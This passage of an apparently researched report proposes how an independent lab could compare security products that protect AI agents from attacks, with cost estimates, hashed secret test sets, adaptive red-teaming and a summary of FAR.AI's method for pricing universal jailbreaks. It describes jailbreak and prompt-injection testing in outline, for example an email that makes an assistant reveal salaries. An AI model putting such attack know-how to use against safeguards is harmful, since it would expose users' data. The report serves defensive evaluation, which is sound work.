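The fixed tests need about 2,300 agent runs, 1,400 for attacks and 900 for ordinary tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of agents that play games, reports a cost of about $5,200 for 675 runs and some related work, or $7.70 per run. At that price, the company's runs would cost about $18,000. Short email tasks should cost much less, and at 50 cents each the total would be $1,150. Staff time is therefore the main expense, and writing attacks takes more of it than any other task.

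### What small buyers can pool or skip

A small company could test one product in blocking mode only, with about 33 scenarios, 100 ordinary tasks and one day of adaptive testing, which might take 15 days in total. If 20 of the scenarios work with the product off, two misses would be strong evidence against a 99% claim, because a product that good would miss two or more of 20 less than 2% of the time. Zero misses would be much less informative, since the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Even a small test needs ordinary tasks and runs with the product off.

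Companies that use the same agent platform could share a test environment and pool their attacks. Five companies that each contributed 20 working scenarios would have 100. Each company would still have to replay its own ordinary work to measure false positives. Sharing the scenarios more widely also makes it more likely that a vendor will get them.

NIST started something similar for AI models in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that outside experts can contribute datasets that model developers never see. NIST tests leading models on these datasets and gives the contributors the comparative results. The programme does not cover security products, so buyers of guardrails would have to organise their own version.

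A company can skip most of the test if its assistant does not need to email people outside the company. It can remove that permission, which might take an afternoon, and then check the restriction by having the assistant try to send a few outside emails.

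## What a trustworthy comparative testing regime would need

Few companies can spend 55 days testing two products, and those that do will repeat one another's work. Buyers could instead jointly fund one lab to compare the products for all of them. AMTSO adopted its guidelines for testing agentic security products on 2 September 2026, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. The June draft of those guidelines mostly covered how to run and score a scenario. A shared regime also needs rules about where the products come from, who sees the attacks and who pays. The costs below are estimates for a round of ten products, assuming staff cost $1,000 a day.

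### Buying what a customer would get

The lab chooses products by a published rule, such as the ten that buyers ask about most. It buys each one through a company that the vendor does not associate with testing, then compares it with what other customers receive. In Qihoo's case, labs could check which engines were switched on, but a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers shows a customer only its verdicts, so the lab needs help from real customers. It could send the same 500 control texts through its own account and a volunteer's, then compare the verdicts. If the vendor had given the lab a special version that changed 2% of verdicts, about ten of the 500 would differ. The lab should also send the texts twice through one account to measure how much the verdicts vary between identical runs.

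Licences at an assumed $10,000 each and 40 days of work would bring the cost to $140,000. The main risk is that an anonymous buyer gets no help from the vendor and may configure the product badly, as NSS Labs said it had done with CrowdStrike's Falcon. The lab should therefore record the verdicts on the control texts before it identifies itself and lets the vendor check the settings. It can then rerun the texts and publish whatever changed. Once the lab has identified itself, the vendor knows which account to treat well, so the lab should keep a second account that it never discloses.

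### A secret test set with a public fingerprint

Vendors must not see the scenarios in advance, but a lab with a secret test set could alter it after seeing the results. The lab should therefore publish a cryptographic hash of the test set before testing begins. A hash is the kind of fingerprint that antivirus products use to identify files. When the lab later releases the scenarios, anyone can recompute the hash and check that they haven't changed.

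1. The lab puts the scenarios and scoring rules in one file and adds a long random number, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the contents.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters, and publishes them.
3. It tests all the products within the same few days, because vendors' servers will see the attacks.
4. It releases the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash, which will not match if the lab has changed even a comma.

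The hash does not show that the scenarios were good, or that no vendor had seen them in advance. A dishonest lab could also publish hashes for five files and later release only the one that favoured a sponsor. An outside body such as AMTSO should therefore keep a register with one hash per test.

New scenarios take a long time to write. If 60% of the attacks work with no product running, the lab has to write about 670 scenarios to get 400 working ones, which takes about 84 eight-hour days at an hour each. Changing the set also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, since a product's score may fall from 95% to 90% only because the attacks became harder. The lab can check for this by running the same version of an open-source detector in every round. If the detector's score falls too, harder attacks probably explain at least part of the drop.

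### A fixed part and an equal budget for attackers

All ten products face the 400 working scenarios, but even with that many, the lab should not rank them from first to tenth. Ten products make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, comparing each pair with a 5% risk of error would produce about two false differences. It would be better to publish groups of products that did not reliably differ in the test. The lab should also say how many distinct ideas its attacks are based on. In the 2025 firewall test, for instance, the 5,752 evasions belonged to 53 categories, according to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*.

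In the adaptive part, two skilled testers spend 40 hours each on every product, with $5,000 per product for automated attacks. That comes to $150,000. Equal hours do not guarantee that every product is tested equally hard, because a tester who already knows one product's weakness may break it in the first hour. Using two testers reduces this problem only a little.

AI attackers are easier to standardise, since the lab can give each one the same model, instructions and number of attempts. But vendors can use the same models. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that Cisco would add an Anthropic model to its attack-testing service. A vendor that guessed which model the lab used could practise against it, so the lab should use several and name them only after the test.

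### Pricing a break

The adaptive results need a unit of measurement. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes an executive at an attack-testing company who wants benchmarks of AI hacking to measure the effort or cost an attack requires. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published a leaderboard that measures the strength of AI models' safeguards in dollars. It covers jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

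1. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources.
2. They combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker chose 500 more combinations.
3. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains, such as biology and cyberattacks. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and the survivors of that stage faced the domain's full set of 72.
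4. They called an attack "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.
5. They divided what they had spent on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
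| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two figures are statistical bounds. Even after a thousand failures, about three attacks in a thousand could still work, so an attacker searching the same way should expect to need more than 300 attempts. The bound is the same for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, including Grok in biology, so it mostly reflects the size of the search and does not show that Claude and GPT are equally strong.

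A simple average also treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues' more careful estimate is roughly

cost per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs five cents. The attacker tries each candidate 8 times and the most promising 10% another 95 times each, which averages 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 works and near-duplicates double the number the attacker must try, the expected cost of finding one that works is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $87.50.

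The formula used to calculate the cost of an attack greatly affects the result. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, but the more careful method gives $206. The models kept the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

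A lab could use the same unit for agent security products. Suppose it costs $200 to find an email that reliably makes the assistant reveal salaries with the product off, and $3,000 with it on. The product has made the attack 15 times as expensive. If nobody can break the unprotected assistant within the budget, the lab cannot measure what the product adds. The low baseline limited the commissioned test of auto mode in a similar way.

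The unit has several weaknesses. FAR.AI's prices apply only to an attacker who already has its toolkit, and they leave out skilled labour. Forty hours of a tester's time at $1,000 a day costs $5,000, about 86 times the price for Grok. The attacks were fixed in advance and targeted chat models without tools. Because attacks that adapt to the target cost much more to run, Timm and colleagues left them out, although they can be especially effective against the strongest models. Prices will also change whenever AI companies change their rates, so a lab should publish the number of attempts and hours as well.

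Comparing the price of an attack with what an attacker could gain from one victim is risky, because an attacker who breaks a popular product can reuse the attack on its other customers. gentic.news describes a benchmark called ACE that measures the average spending needed to exploit an agent, and suggests that a price of $10.21 might deter someone from stealing data worth $5. But an attack that costs $14,200 to find costs only $14.20 per victim if it works on a thousand customers.

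### More than one agent and model

AI models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the guardrail vendor F5, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 in July and Grok 4.3 a 16.25. A product could get quite different test results with these two models, and AMTSO's draft warns against building a test set around one model or agent host.

The lab could run its full test on an email assistant with a fairly weak model, then repeat parts of it with a stronger model and with a coding agent. The repeats would add about $56,000. If 60% of the 670 scenarios work against the weak model and 5% work against the strong one, the lab gets about 400 usable attacks on the weak model and 34 on the strong one. The weak model therefore gives much more information about the product, but many buyers will use the strong one. With 34 attacks, the lab could spot a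 product that fails badly on the strong model, but it could not tell two decent products apart. A buyer using a third model would still need to run a small test of its own.

### Results that expire

Each published score should list the test date and the versions of the product and model tested. The score should expire after six months, or sooner if the vendor significantly changes the product or the AI company replaces the model.

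Vendors may not announce every change, so the lab could send 200 retired scenarios through its accounts each month, for about $4,000. A sudden shift in the verdicts would show that something had changed. The results would be useless for measuring protection, because vendors will know these attacks by then.

If a product changes every month, its score will nearly always be out of date. The lab could keep the old score online, labelled "previous version", and rerun a sample of attacks to check whether the score still roughly holds. A vendor's assurance that an update only improved the product is not enough. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for information, points out that weaknesses in agents are harder to reproduce reliably than ordinary software flaws, and that it is harder to confirm that a fix works in other contexts.

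### Publication, withdrawals and money

The lab has to be able to publish without the vendor's permission. It needs a lawyer to read each product's licence before it buys, and money to defend itself if a vendor sues over the results. An allowance of $60,000 per round for advice and insurance would not pay for a long lawsuit. Legislation to protect testers would help more. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that outsiders who look for flaws in AI systems need legal protection.

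Vendors have good reason to fear testers' mistakes, since NSS Labs took two years to retract its score for Falcon. Vendors should get two weeks to dispute their results and have their replies printed next to the scores, but they should not be able to block publication.

The lab should also list every product it selected, including those whose vendors refused to sell, cancelled a licence or withdrew. Suppose ten products stop 50%, 55% and so on up to 95% of attacks, for an average of 72.5%. If the worst three leave, the average rises to 80% even though no product has improved. Listing the withdrawals takes almost no work. Some vendors will have harmless reasons for leaving, such as discontinuing the product, so the lab should give each vendor's reason and note whether the vendor had already seen its results.

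The lab should be paid before anyone knows the scores. Buyers could subscribe, or all vendors could pay the same non-refundable fee, but the lab should not later sell vendors the right to use their scores in marketing. Subscriptions create fewer conflicts of interest but may not raise enough money. Vendor fees are easier to raise, but several large vendors could jointly threaten to stop paying. A mixture of subscriptions and public grants is probably safest.

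### Checking the lab

An outside auditor should confirm the hash matches, look for undisclosed business between the lab and the vendors, and rejudge a random sample of results from the recordings. If 5% of the lab's verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The auditor could also enter two dummy products, one that does nothing and one that blocks everything. A sound test would give the first no credit for attacks the model refused and show the second blocking every legitimate task.

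FAR.AI's work shows why a second review of human labels matters. Its team labelled 600 responses by hand to check its automatic judge, and the judge disagreed with the human labels on 84. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict and changed the original human label in 18 cases. Against the corrected labels, the automatic judge still missed 24% of the real jailbreaks.

An audit might take 30 days and cost $30,000. An auditor hired by the lab has a reason to be lenient, so the subscribers should hire the auditor instead. If the test methods are open, a second lab can also check the results by repeating the test. NetSecOPEN's *What Every Enterprise Should Know About Security Product Testing* (2022) promotes open methods for testing network security products.

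### Conflicts between the requirements

**Repeatability of adaptive tests.** A second lab can rerun an attack that worked, but it can't reproduce how the first lab's testers found it. If the second lab's testers don't find the attack themselves, nobody can tell whether the first lab was skilled, lucky or biased. Scoring a fixed set of attacks separately from adaptive ones, which testers adjust in response to the product's defenses, keeps the fixed scores repeatable but leaves the adaptive scores uncertain. Using an AI attacker with a recorded version and settings would reduce that uncertainty, although its choices can also vary between runs.

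Outsiders cannot review the test scenarios until the lab releases them, which happens after the scores are published. A few reviewers could see the scenarios earlier under a confidentiality agreement, but each reviewer adds to the risk of a leak. Lakera's private test has the same problem.

**Disclosure and safety.** Once the lab publishes a working attack, anyone can use it against customers whose products still miss it. AMTSO's draft tells testers either to follow responsible disclosure, giving vendors time to fix a flaw first, or to redact the dangerous parts. FAR.AI published a redacted report and offers the full one to governments, AI developers and established security researchers, so ordinary buyers have to trust those readers. If the lab hashes every scenario separately, it can release most of them on time and hold back the few that remain dangerous. But some weaknesses may have no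 complete fix, so the lab would have to set a final release date or accept that nobody outside will ever check those scenarios.

Running tests more often but with fewer scenarios makes each result less precise. Using a quarter as many scenarios doubles the margin of error, and a test with 100 working scenarios could miss most of the differences that buyers care about.

### Governments, bounties and insurers

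A government evaluator could do this work instead of an independent lab. It would not depend on vendors' fees and might be able to hire better attackers. In the United States, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, is developing voluntary guidelines on agent security, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) welcomed in March. In Britain, the AI Security Institute attacks AI models' safeguards. Its researcher Xander Davies said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that social media made jailbreaking look very easy, while some companies' papers made it look hard. A neutral body with skilled staff could do a lot to resolve such disagreements about guardrails. But both agencies concentrate on AI models, and neither seems to publish comparisons of the products that protect agents.

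Governments could instead accredit private labs, as they do for European certification. This would help buyers identify competent labs and might pay for the audits. But the Common Criteria show that accreditation does little if the authority never removes a bad lab, and that certificates cannot keep up with products that change every month.

Bounties pay outsiders for each working attack. Longpre favours such rewards for flaws in AI systems, along with a shared way of reporting the flaws. A vendor pays only for results and may hear from people it could never have hired. An unclaimed bounty of $10,000 is hard to interpret because perhaps nobody tried to claim it. Popular products also attract more attackers, so the number of successful claims is a poor way to compare products. An open competition to attack identical copies of an agent, each protected by a different product, would be fairer.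 Both bounties and competitions could supply a lab with new attacks.

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether an agent is secure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed the AIUC-1 standard, which includes technical tests at least every quarter. According to Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to do the audits, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, and the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance backed by the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its registry.

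AIUC compares this to crash tests. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025). An insurer that certifies bad agents should lose money on claims, so it has a better incentive than a certifier that only collects fees. But *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile, explains that AIUC combines the standard, the audit programme and the insurance. AIUC gains customers now by granting certificates, while claims may come years later, and many may never come because a company that doesn't notice a leak of its salary data won't file one.

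AIUC-1 also certifies a particular agent, so it does not tell buyers which guardrail is best. Insurers might help most by publishing their records of insurance claims, broken down by security product. Researchers could then test whether lab scores predict losses, which antivirus researchers found very hard to do.

### Restricting the agent instead

Many buyers could reduce the need for detection by limiting what the agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an email agent might read messages only from trusted senders or send mail only to approved recipients. It also describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL checks every action against fixed rules, so text in a stranger's email cannot quietly change what the program does.

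Such limits can make an agent less useful. A customer service agent, for example, has to read messages from strangers and answer them. Someone can also set the limits up wrongly, so they still need testing.

The lab should include an agent with restricted permissions and no security product in every comparison, and report how many ordinary tasks it completes. If the restrictions alone stop 98% of attacks and prevent 2% of ordinary tasks, a product that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of ordinary tasks is not worth buying for that job.

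### What one round would cost

Liles, in *The times, they are a-changing* (1 December 2026), proposed "continuous independent assurance" for security products in general, in which outside testers would use adaptive attacks and produce repeatable evidence. Liles wants independent evaluators to check whether vendors' fixes work and how quickly their defences respond, and says research is still needed on what works and what it would cost to sustain.

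Liles works for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Cisco sells firewalls and an agent security product, AI Defense. Cisco Talos says his main job is working with Cisco's product teams, whose products outside labs test. Cisco's firewalls did badly in the 2023 and 2025 comparisons, so the company has a reason to prefer tests that also give credit for later fixes. A large vendor can also respond to a continuous test more easily than a startup can. The proposal is still sensible, because an annual result is of little use for products that change every month.

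The table shows the estimated cost of a single round, based on about 34,000 agent runs at $2 each. That covers five baseline runs of each attack, three runs of each working attack with each product, and 1,000 ordinary tasks.

| Item | Person-days | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test plan, notices to vendors and hash | 20 | $20,000 |
| Two agents with invented data | 40 | $40,000 |
| 770 attack scenarios, including 100 for the coding agent | 96 | $96,000 |
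| 1,000 ordinary tasks | 13 | $13,000 |
| Buying, installing and checking ten products | 40 | $140,000 |
| Agent runs and checking the results | 60 | $128,000 |
| Adaptive attacks | 100 | $150,000 |
| Disputes and retests | 30 | $30,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | – | $60,000 |
| Analysis and report | 25 | $25,000 |
| Outside audit | 30 | $30,000 |
| Total | 454 | $732,000 |

The monthly checks, frozen detector, dummy products and restricted agent would add less than $40,000 over six months. Several assumptions could easily be too low. If each scenario took two hours to write, testers needed twice as long for the adaptive attacks, and runs cost $7.70 each, as they did in the study of game-playing agents, the total would be about $1.1 million. The adaptive attacks may take even longer. Cisco (2025) says it takes 7 to 15 weeks to test one AI model by hand, compared with two working weeks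 per product here, but Cisco sells an automated alternative and so has a reason to emphasise how slow manual testing is.

A $732,000 round would cost about as much as 13 companies would spend if each tested two products on its own. Split among 100 subscribers, it would cost $7,320 each. Two rounds a year would cost about $1.5 million and monthly rounds $8.8 million, minus some savings from reusing the agents.

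Time, more than money, may limit how often a lab can test. The dates AMTSO lists for SecureIQLab's guardrail test allow 17 weeks from vendor notification to publication. A lab would also need time before each round to write new attacks. One lab could therefore manage at most about two full rounds a year, with small monthly checks in between.
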